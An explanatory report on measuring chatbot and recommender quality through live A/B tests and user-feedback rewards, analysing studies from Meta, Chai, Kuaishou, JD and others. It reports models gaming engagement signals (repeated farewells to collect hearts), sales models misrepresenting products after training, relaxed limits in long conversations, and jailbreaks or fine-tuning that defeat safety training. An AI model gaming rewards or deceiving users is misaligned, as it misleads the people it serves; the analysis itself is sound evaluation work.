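Trained refusals fail much more often against people who set out to defeat them than against ordinary requests. Persistence alone helps an attacker. If a refusal fails once in 1,000 independent attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests by counting a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

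The newest models are considerably harder to manipulate. Anthropic reports that an automated attacker run by the security company Gray Swan got useful information from Claude Fable 5.1 for none of 100 harmful cybersecurity queries and for two of 100 that could serve good or bad ends. In long conversations, which remain a weak point, Anthropic's reviewers saw the model occasionally relax a limit it had set earlier or accept a claimed academic purpose too easily. Because of such results, developers supplement the model's training with filters and monitoring.

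Further fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that fine-tuning can override a model's trained limits, and they note that anyone with full access to a model's weights can remove its safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that even training on harmless data made refusals less reliable. A retailer that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own product descriptions therefore needs to measure both safety and unnecessary refusals again on the finished version, with the system prompt and filters its customers will get.

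## Testing a chatbot on live users

An A/B test directly measures how users respond to a chatbot, which paid raters and AI judges can only estimate. The developer randomly gives each user either the current version (the control) or a new one, tracks the same kinds of behaviour in both groups for days or weeks, and compares the averages. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the version and chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow.

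Offline tests should come before live ones, so that users aren't the first to find out that a version is dangerous. Slingshot AI follows this order with Ash, a mental health support chatbot. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the company starts with system prompts that clinicians have reviewed, drops any that do worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy, and then compares the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. Slingshot AI was choosing between prompts, but the same order suits a newly trained model.

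### Choosing what to measure

Chatbot users may continue or abandon a conversation, ask for a different reply, press thumbs up or come back the next day. A test can use any of these signals as its outcome, but each has several possible causes. A long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot needed six attempts to answer. Someone recovering from depression may stop using a support chatbot because they feel better. *SAGE* defends using next-day return partly by noting that people who used Ash more also improved more on a depression questionnaire. This is a correlation, and people may have kept using Ash because they felt better.

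*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose a user signal for training its assistant, Meta AI. Meta wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to lasting satisfaction, and settled on the heart that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, but Meta AI has enough users to supply 100,000 training examples.

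To check the link with lasting satisfaction, the researchers looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Their regression adjusted for how many prompts each person had sent on the first day and how often they had generated images. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation with staying, followed by thumbs up, while thumbs down had a negative correlation.

This check compares different people. Someone who likes the chatbot on the first day may both send hearts and come back, in which case training the chatbot to collect more hearts would not bring anyone back. Testing this requires an experiment that changes the replies and then measures who returns.

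Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to fictional characters, ran an early experiment of this kind. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a 6-billion-parameter model to write four replies to each message and a reward model to pick which one to show. This method, called best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The team trained three reward models to predict different user behaviour, tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and compared these groups with one whose chatbot used no reward model.

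| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of the control group were still active on day 30, a rise of 30.3% would make it 13%. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points. Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most did the least to retain users, so conversation length would have been a poor way to choose a model for retention. The chatbot was weak by current standards, and the paper reads like a draft, with one result still given as "X%".

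Retention is also only a proxy. Chai's later *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) says that retention may not match a developer's actual goal, but the replacement it proposes, average time spent per user, also measures engagement.

Irvine and colleagues also found that an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a delay of two seconds by 6%. A larger model could therefore lose an A/B test because it is slower, even if it writes better replies.

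### Predicting the result before launch

Live tests are slow and expose users to bad versions, so developers try to predict the outcome first. Han and colleagues trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart. They trained it on a million replies, each labelled by whether it had received one. Few replies receive hearts, so the researchers raised the share with hearts in the training data to 10%.

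Hearts differ from ordinary preference data because nobody compares two answers to the same prompt. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers discarded one answer from each pair in Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer.

Given one new reply that had received a heart and one that had not, P[Love] scored the first higher about 85% of the time. To test it on whole chatbots, the researchers scored replies from ten earlier versions of Meta's model to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but a correlation in that range is still good enough to reject a poor version before any user sees it.

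However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions on P[Love], so the test doesn't show how accurate the forecast remains under over-optimisation. For the two versions that Meta later trained on P[Love], the average score rose by 18% and 33%, and the live rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, so the forecast ranked them correctly. The percentages need not match, because P[Love] was trained on data with about 100 times the usual share of hearts. Han and colleagues warn that distant outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict this way.

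### Reading Meta's live test

The live test compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Meta trained all three with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on the judgements of expert annotators. The weight on P[Love], the user-feedback reward, was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Everything else was the same, so the test is an ablation of that reward. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

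| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts, live | Helpfulness score | Violation rate | Over-refusal rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores, violation rates and over-refusal rates come from offline tests on fixed sets of prompts.

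A baseline rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so the other versions received about 1,097 and 1,280. To judge whether such differences could be chance, the researchers divided each difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_t - p_c}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N} + \dfrac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}}$$

Here $p_t$ and $p_c$ are the rates of hearts for the trained version and the control, and $N$ is a million. The paper pools the two rates in the denominator, which changes almost nothing here. A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. For the smaller rise, $z$ is 0.0097 ÷ 0.0046, or about 2.1, and the 95% interval for the rise is roughly 1% to 19%. For the larger rise, $z$ is about 5.9 and the interval is 19% to 37%.

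This calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can send many prompts. One user may give 20 hearts in a week and another none. As with several judgements of the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of prompts per user and $\rho$ the correlation between one user's reactions. This divides $z$ by the square root of that factor.

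The 9.7% rise stops being significant once the factor exceeds 1.17. If users sent ten prompts each, a correlation of 0.02 would be enough to exceed it. The 28% rise would stay significant up to a factor of almost 9, which would require a correlation of about 0.9 with ten prompts per user. The 28% rise is therefore solid, while the 9.7% rise is plausible but unproven. The study reports the number of prompts but not the number of users, so readers can't calculate the true factor.

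Planning ahead avoids some of this trouble. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_c$ to $p_t$, each group needs about

$$N = \frac{7.84\,\big[p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)\big]}{(p_t - p_c)^2}$$

independent observations. To detect a 10% rise from a base of 0.1%, that comes to about 1.6 million prompts per group, and more if users send several each. A commoner signal needs far fewer.

### What earned the extra hearts

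The versions trained to get more hearts sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their replies were about as long as before, so length does not explain the gain in hearts. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

People often send a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, and the chatbots learned to say goodbye more often. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with a weight of 0.3 answered with repeated farewells. Han and colleagues didn't see this repetition at a weight of 0.1, although "bye" had already become nearly three times as common.

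The reported losses of helpfulness, 4% and 16%, are percentages of a reward score, and they mean little because the scale has no fixed zero. The gaps in score are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56%.

The violation rate on adversarial prompts rose by more than a percentage point in both trained versions. It is hard to say whether that was chance without the number of test prompts, but a likely cause is that hearts, like other feedback from ordinary users, discouraged refusals. P[Love] tended to give low scores even to proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

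Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but P[Love] did not distinguish well between true and false answers. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. The 28% rise is good evidence that users liked the chatbot's manner, but it isn't evidence that its answers became more accurate.

### Eight releases of a social chatbot

Meta has also repeatedly tested the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. For each version, the team gathered recent conversations, had annotators compare replies, updated the reward models and retrained the chatbot. It then ran a seven-day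 A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

The tests used two measures of engagement:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i}{7}, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group, $d_i$ is the number of days on which user $i$ was active, and $S_i$ is that user's total activity over the week, such as messages sent. $A_i$ is 1 if the user was active that week and 0 otherwise. Depth is therefore an average over active users only, so it can mislead. Suppose 40 people in the control group send 20 messages each. If a new version keeps them all and attracts ten more people who send five each, depth falls from 20 to 17, though nobody chats less.

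The table shows the change in each measure with its approximate 95% margin of error. It also shows how often Meta's reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, for user prompts and for internal testers' prompts.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
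| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight releases improved on the baseline. Each of the two measures rose in seven releases, but both rose in only six, and both gains were statistically significant in only four. The margins of error are more trustworthy than those in the heart study, because the researchers added up each user's activity before calculating the variance between users.

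Version 12 is the clearest failure. Its replies to users' prompts won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons, the highest rate of any release, yet depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation and recommend keeping the win rate below 65%. Their results give little support for that limit, since versions 11 and 14 exceeded it and were among the most successful releases. The gap between version 12's two win rates set it apart more clearly, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other release. That gap looks like the better warning sign, though the evidence for it is a single failure.

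The releases also included changes other than training. Version 9 introduced pictures on request. This feature alone raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, which accounts for the release's whole gain. In version 10, the chatbot began to add pictures without being asked. Some smaller tests isolated one choice at a time. In one, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's users produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training the same starting model on prompts from earlier versions. No test compared versions with and without preference training.

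Meta's goal was engagement, but it based its main reward on annotators' comparisons. It used predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Users often didn't give a thumbs up to a useful clarifying question, but waited for the final answer or the pleasantries at the end. Nie and colleagues liken the habit of giving a thumbs up to pleasantries to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

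A week is also a short time, and people may use a new version more because it is new. If all eight measured changes in breadth had lasted, they would have compounded to a gain of about 21%. Total engagement grew over the period, but the researchers caution that model updates were not the only cause. A developer can measure how much of a gain lasts by keeping a small random group of users on an old version for several months.

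### Checking quality during a live test

A test at RedNote, a Chinese social platform, comes closer to measuring what training on a quality reward does for live users. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained the model that writes answers in the platform's AI search, and the control was a supervised model without the reinforcement learning. The rewards did not come from user signals. Fixed rules and AI judges, which the researchers had calibrated against expert ratings, scored each answer on several basic requirements, such as agreement with the retrieved sources, and on qualities such as conciseness. The final reward was

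$$R = B \times U, \qquad B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln\frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)$$

where $U$ is a weighted average of the scores for the other qualities, and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the scores for the $m$ basic requirements, each between 0 and 1. An answer that meets every requirement keeps its full reward. One that completely fails one requirement out of six still keeps 46% of it, so the formula discourages an invented fact without ruling it out.

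In the live test, the share of answers that counted as properly read rose by 1.03% and repeat searches fell by 2.81%, both statistically significant changes. People may have repeated fewer searches because they got the right answer or because they believed a wrong one. The evidence on accuracy came from offline tests. The average score for avoiding hallucination rose from 0.918 to 0.984, but the system that scored the answers had also supplied the training reward. Experts also preferred the trained model's answers in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, with factual consistency among their criteria.

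CharacterFlywheel's evidence on quality also comes from outside its live tests. An AI judge counted violations of the characters' instructions, such as using the wrong tone or dropping the assigned personality, in chats where staff and experts mildly challenged the characters. The share of replies with these violations, which are partly a measure of coherence, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Most of the fall came before the public launch. On a broader set of chats covering all 15 versions, Nie and colleagues report a smaller fall, from about 27% to 16%.

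They also track unnecessary refusals of users' requests, but their figures conflict. The refusal rate falls from over 20% to under 5% in the text, but from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15 in the detailed results. Users' growing engagement did not reveal that version 7 scored below the standard Llama model of the same size on knowledge and reasoning. It scored 79.5% against 83.6% on a broad multiple-choice exam and 50.5% against 68.0% on a set of hard mathematics problems. By version 14 the exam score had recovered, but the mathematics score was only 58.7%.

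A live test can measure quality directly if the developer draws a random sample of replies from each group and has people check them without knowing which version wrote them. The first reply to each new user is the fairest one to check, because the user wrote the prompt before seeing anything from the chatbot. These first prompts differ between the two groups only by chance, whereas later prompts depend on earlier replies. The developer needs about 2,500 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 8% to 6%.

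Meta's characters run behind filters that automatically block unsafe prompts and replies, which can hide a difference in safety between two versions. The developer should count what the filters block in each group of users as well as what gets through.

### Learning from what users write next

A follow-up message such as "that's the wrong year" shows what was wrong with a reply, while a heart shows only that the user liked it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages retried an earlier request and included some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite the criticised replies in line with the feedback, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites.

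Ten people, who judged 50 replies each, preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time. But most of the gain may have come from something other than the feedback. In comparisons with ChatGPT scored by an AI judge, the original model won 32.5% of the time, a version trained on rewrites made without the feedback won 46.3%, and the version that used the feedback won 52.0%. The raw data were also noisy. Training added 23.4 points on the researchers' test of user preferences when a filter removed poor examples, but only 2.5 points without it.

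Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. They show the model the user's next message, $o$, and calculate how much this changes the probability of each token $y_i$ in the reply it followed:

$$A_i = \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid x, o, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}$$

Training makes a token more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of the first unnecessary word from 60% to 10%, its $A_i$ is about −1.8, so training makes that word less probable. When the user's next message is about something else, the $A_i$ values stay close to zero.

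After training on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved modestly, from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of general helpfulness and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a knowledge test. When trained on randomly chosen conversations, it reached only 50.7% on the first test and did not improve on the second.

Other work has found follow-ups less useful. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained models on replies that a stronger model had rewritten to address users' complaints. The training helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

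Evaluations by AI judges may understate the benefit of user feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used four methods to plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, they changed an instruction for deleting inactive users from a database so that it deleted every user. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

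Yet when an AI judge compared the larger model's two attempts, it preferred the one made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, with the rest ties. Even when only the attempt with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked it just 54.6% of the time. The pattern was similar in 1,000 real conversations, but there the program that checked whether an error had been fixed agreed only weakly with human checkers. The experiment is direct evidence that users' corrections can make an answer more accurate, but the researchers repaired single answers and did not train a model on the corrections.

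Users can also teach a chatbot to be less safe. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average, partly because people thanked the chatbot for doing things it should have refused. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards misleading or harmful replies if it keeps learning from them. A developer who adopts one of these methods should therefore screen the conversations for unsafe requests. None of the four studies tested a retrained model on live users, so the developer should then run an A/B test that measures accuracy and safety as well as engagement.

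## Testing recommendation and advertising systems

Shops, video apps and advertising platforms also run live tests, but they usually count clicks, watch time or purchases, which say little about the quality of a text. For example, the sale of a jacket described as "waterproof" doesn't show that the description is accurate, because the shopper can't check it until after buying the jacket and wearing it in the rain.

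Most "generative" recommenders use the same kind of neural network as a chatbot, but they output short codes that stand for products or videos instead of prose. A code can't be untrue or badly phrased, so improvements in these systems come from choosing better items rather than writing better text.

Meta's advertising model and the search-suggestion models at the phone maker OPPO and the shopping site Taobao generate text, while the recommenders at the retailer JD and the video platform Kuaishou output codes. All of them learned mainly from user behavior rather than from the judgments of people who compared outputs under written instructions.

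### Advertising copy trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertisement that an advertiser has written. The advertiser can run up to five versions, edit the suggestions or ignore them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained for this tool on the past performance of advertisements.

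Advertisers often try several texts with the same picture, title and audience. Meta paired these texts and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that led to a click) as preferred. This gave about 7 million pairs, all written by people. Meta trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, then used PPO with a KL penalty and an extra penalty for length.

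The reward model picked the better of two new texts only about 57% of the time, compared with 69.6% for InstructGPT's. Noise in the data probably explains part of this. A text needed only 2,000 views to qualify, and at that number a text with a true click-through rate of 3% could easily show a rate from 2.3% to 3.7%, so the "preferred" text in a pair sometimes had the higher rate only by chance.

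The live test ran for 10 weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the imitation model from which AdLlama's reinforcement learning had started, so the test isolates the effect of that reinforcement learning. The imitation model had been trained on advertisements rewritten either by contractors or by a larger language model.

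Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate than those without it (p = 0.0296), about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% interval for the increase was roughly 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment for the advertisers' past results and other characteristics, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it, a relative difference of 13%. AdLlama very likely increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

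Better wording may not explain all of the increase in clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, for about the same number of advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so having more of them could raise clicks by itself. On the other hand, the results include advertisements that used none of the model's suggestions, which would dilute its measured effect.

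Jiang and colleagues measured clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. They don't report checking whether the advertisements were accurate or followed Meta's advertising policies. They found that too much training made the text irrelevant or repetitive, and they used a second reward model and a small round of human labelling to help choose an earlier version of the model. Advertisers must also approve each text before it runs. They know the product and can remove false claims, but they also profit from the clicks those claims bring.

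### Checking sales copy for false claims

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) checked sales text for accuracy, though with simulated buyers. Two models of about 8 billion parameters wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who read two pitches for each product, commented on them and chose one. One version of each model trained on the winning pitches, and another also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then compared pitches for 1,024 new products with the original descriptions to look for misrepresentation.

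| Model | Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama | None | – | 2.28% |
| Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different versions of Llama, and the "increase in sales" is a win rate of 56.3%. The 14.0% is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. El and Zou averaged three runs of the AI grader, but the results still depend partly on which products they happened to test. Every version misrepresented products more often after training, but each increase is small enough to be due to chance.

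The results for social media posts are larger but contradictory. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts in one version of Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in the matching version of Llama. The gain in persuasion is better established. When people compared 925 pairs of product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama's description 56.2% of the time. Retailers therefore have good reason to check for false claims after training a model on sales, although they can't reliably estimate from this experiment how many to expect.

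### Suggested searches

After answering a question, an assistant may suggest what to ask next. In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write these suggestions for Xiaobu, OPPO's phone assistant. For example, if someone has dropped a phone in water, the assistant might suggest "Help me clean the speaker", which runs a function that pushes water out.

No user sees two sets of suggestions for the same message, so the logs contain no pairs to compare. The researchers therefore used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference training that needs only a good or bad label for each output. They labelled a set of suggestions good if the user clicked on any of them.

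They also weighted the labels. A click from someone who rarely clicks counted for more than usual, as did a non-click from someone who often clicks. Clicked suggestions that ran a phone function could count up to 2.25 times as much, while similar suggestions that users ignored were given no weight. The training data therefore reflected OPPO's wish to promote phone functions as well as its users' choices.

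In a week-long live test in April 2026, each version served 5% of traffic. An AI judge checked whether the suggestions fitted the conversation in 1,000 samples per version.

| Version | Clicks | Click-through rate | Relevant suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% |
| Standard KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% |
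| ToolRec | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% |

ToolRec received 4.74% more clicks than the original model, while relevance fell by 1.4 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning had caused 1.2 points of that fall before the model was trained on clicks. The whole fall could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a drop of 3.0 points to a rise of 0.2. In separate tests of the settings, though, relevance levelled off or declined when the researchers put more weight on phone functions.

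The extra clicks came mostly from people who already clicked a lot. ToolRec got 8.9% more clicks than the original model from users with a high past click-through rate, but only 0.5% more from those with a low one. A company looking only at the overall gain could miss that many users barely responded.

Taobao suggests searches before the shopper has typed anything. In *AIGQ*, Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for these suggestions, rewarding predicted clicks, overlap with reference searches and suitable length, and penalising repetition. In a 30-day live test, the new system raised click-through by 7.42% and orders by 10.31%. The test compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. Xu and colleagues report no check for misleading or unsafe suggestions.

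The offline tests also measured variety. Suggestions from one supervised model covered an average of 7.5 product categories, and standard reinforcement learning cut this to 4.7. A version that rewarded each suggestion separately, instead of the list as a whole, averaged 6.7. It also matched more of the searches in users' records, so better predictions did not require a narrower list.

### Recommenders that output item codes

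JD's recommender gives each product a code of three numbers. A neural network turns the product's picture and description into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts products into groups and smaller subgroups. Two similar kettles might have the codes 41-7-12 and 41-7-90. The recommender reads the codes of products a shopper has viewed or bought and predicts the next code, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

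In *GenRec*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of a new model on JD's home page for a month, each with 10% of traffic. Compared with JD's existing system, the supervised version raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. After reinforcement learning, the gains were 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement came from the supervised model, and reinforcement learning added about 0.9% to clicks and 1.3% to transactions over the supervised version.

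Even that small addition is hard to interpret. Both versions did significantly better than the old system, but the paper gives no significance test between the two. Their "exposure rate", which the paper doesn't define, also differed, at 48.7% and 57.3%. If it is the share of displayed products that came from GenRec, the second version may have gained clicks partly because JD showed more of its recommendations.

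The paper's "hallucination rate" (HaR) is the share of generated codes that match no product, so it does not measure false statements. The hit rate in the next table measures how often the model's top 50 suggestions included a product that the shopper went on to choose.

| Training | Codes that match no product | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 4.96% | 71.9% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 6.03% | 72.5% |
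| JD's modified version | 2.68% | 74.4% |
| Standard version without the relevance check | 1.75% | 69.8% |

Standard reinforcement learning raised the rate of invalid codes, probably because it had no term to keep the model close to codes that real shoppers had chosen. It only made codes with above-average rewards more probable and other codes less probable. JD's version added a term that kept the probability high for products shoppers had clicked on or bought, and invalid codes fell by more than half.

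JD normally gave its model no reward for recommending irrelevant products. Without that rule, the model had the lowest rate of invalid product codes but also the worst hit rate, because it learned to produce valid codes for real products that shoppers didn't want. Choosing a recommender by its "hallucination rate" alone would have favored this version.

The problem was more serious at Kuaishou, where more than half of the codes its recommender generated after reinforcement learning matched no video, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). The report attributes this to a "squeezing effect". Training probably lowered the probabilities of so many valid codes that they were hardly more probable than meaningless ones. Adding a reward for valid codes raised their share to 95%, and watch time increased by 0.30%.

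The earlier *OneRec* (2025) describes how Kuaishou first applied preference training. The recommender generated 128 lists of videos for a user, and a reward model trained on past behaviour scored them. The best and worst lists formed a pair for DPO, without human comparisons. In a live test with 1% of traffic, the recommender increased watch time over the old system by 1.21% before preference training and by 1.68% after it.

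Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation*, report that standard preference training often did worse than supervised training alone. They blame rewards that penalize every wrong item equally, and propose penalizing a wrong item more heavily the more confident the model was in it. They call these confident mistakes "hallucinations", though the items may be real and suitable, and count as wrong only because the user chose something else.

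Kuaishou also improved its results by using a reward model to select among finished recommendations, as in best-of-n sampling. In a week-long test on its main app, the recommender alone raised time spent by 0.01% and lowered likes by 2.00%. With selection by the reward model, time spent rose by 0.54% and likes by 2.43%.

### More watching and more satisfaction

The choice of reward signal can affect which measures improve. In one set of live tests, Kuaishou rewarded its recommender only for how much of each video people watched. Before reinforcement learning, the new system produced 1.62% more watch time than the old one and 4.18% fewer video views. Afterwards, watch time was 3.17% higher and views were 9.87% lower. Users may have found more absorbing videos, or the system may have favoured long ones. A reward that combined several signals raised watch time by 0.21% and views by 0.17%.

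User behaviour can also fail to reveal material that a platform considers poor. *OneRec Technical Report* reports that, without filters, the new system showed many more videos from content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's work. Kuaishou set a limit by hand and reduced the reward for these videos above it. They then appeared 9.59% less often, and watch time stayed about the same. Watch time had not steered the system away from these videos, so someone at the company had to decide that they were a problem.

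Training directly on users' signals doesn't solve this. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares this method, which avoids a reward model's mistakes, with training on a reward model. Time in the app rose by 0.299% with direct signals and 0.269% with the reward model. The difference is well below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant, and both methods still reward users' behaviour.

A reward can also take account of how far down a list users get. Yan and Li (2026), in *ReAlign*, describe a method from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma that calculates the reward for a list of recommendations as

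$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{n} p_t\, v_t, \qquad v_t = \sum_k w_k\, \hat v_{t,k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the chance that a user reaches position $t$, and $\hat v_{t,k}$ is the predicted amount of one kind of engagement, such as clicks or watch time. The company sets the weights $w_k$ by hand. If 20% of users leave after each item, 64% reach the third, so an item worth 10 points adds 6.4 points in third position and 10 in first. Yan and Li tested their method only offline.

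In *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou apply such rewards while the system generates a recommendation. They multiply each candidate's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, the same weighting that gives the optimal model under a KL penalty. Because this doesn't change the underlying model, Kuaishou can switch the system's aim from clicks to virtual gifts without retraining. The paper calls the goal "business value".

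A platform can ask users directly whether they are satisfied. Suppose one version of a video app gets 100 clicks, and in a survey people say they were glad they had watched 80% of the videos they clicked. A new version gets 110 clicks, but people were glad they had watched only 70%. Clicks have risen by 10%, while the number of worthwhile views has fallen from 80 to 77. For a fair comparison, the platform should survey a random sample of views from both groups and check that people in each group are equally likely to reply. Even a fair survey of satisfaction doesn't test accuracy, because viewers may be satisfied with a video that led them to believe something false.

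### Explanations of recommendations

Some systems write a sentence or two about why a user might like a product. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six of them on Amazon products in five categories. A language model split users' reviews into small statements, such as "the material feels cheap", and used these to build a reference explanation for each user and product. The researchers then measured what share of the statements in each generated explanation were supported by the reference.

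The average share of supported statements was between 4.38% and 32.88%, depending on the system and category. Yet the explanations scored from 0.81 to 0.90 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. XRec had the highest share of supported statements in four of the five categories, but it was among the worst systems on similarity measures, so a developer who relied on those would probably have rejected it.

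These low figures mostly measure how well a system predicted what a particular buyer would write, so they don't mean that most of the statements were false. If an explanation mentions that a jumper is machine-washable and the buyer's review doesn't, the statement counts as unsupported even if it is true. The paper doesn't describe any of the six systems as trained on human preferences, so it can't show whether such training would help.

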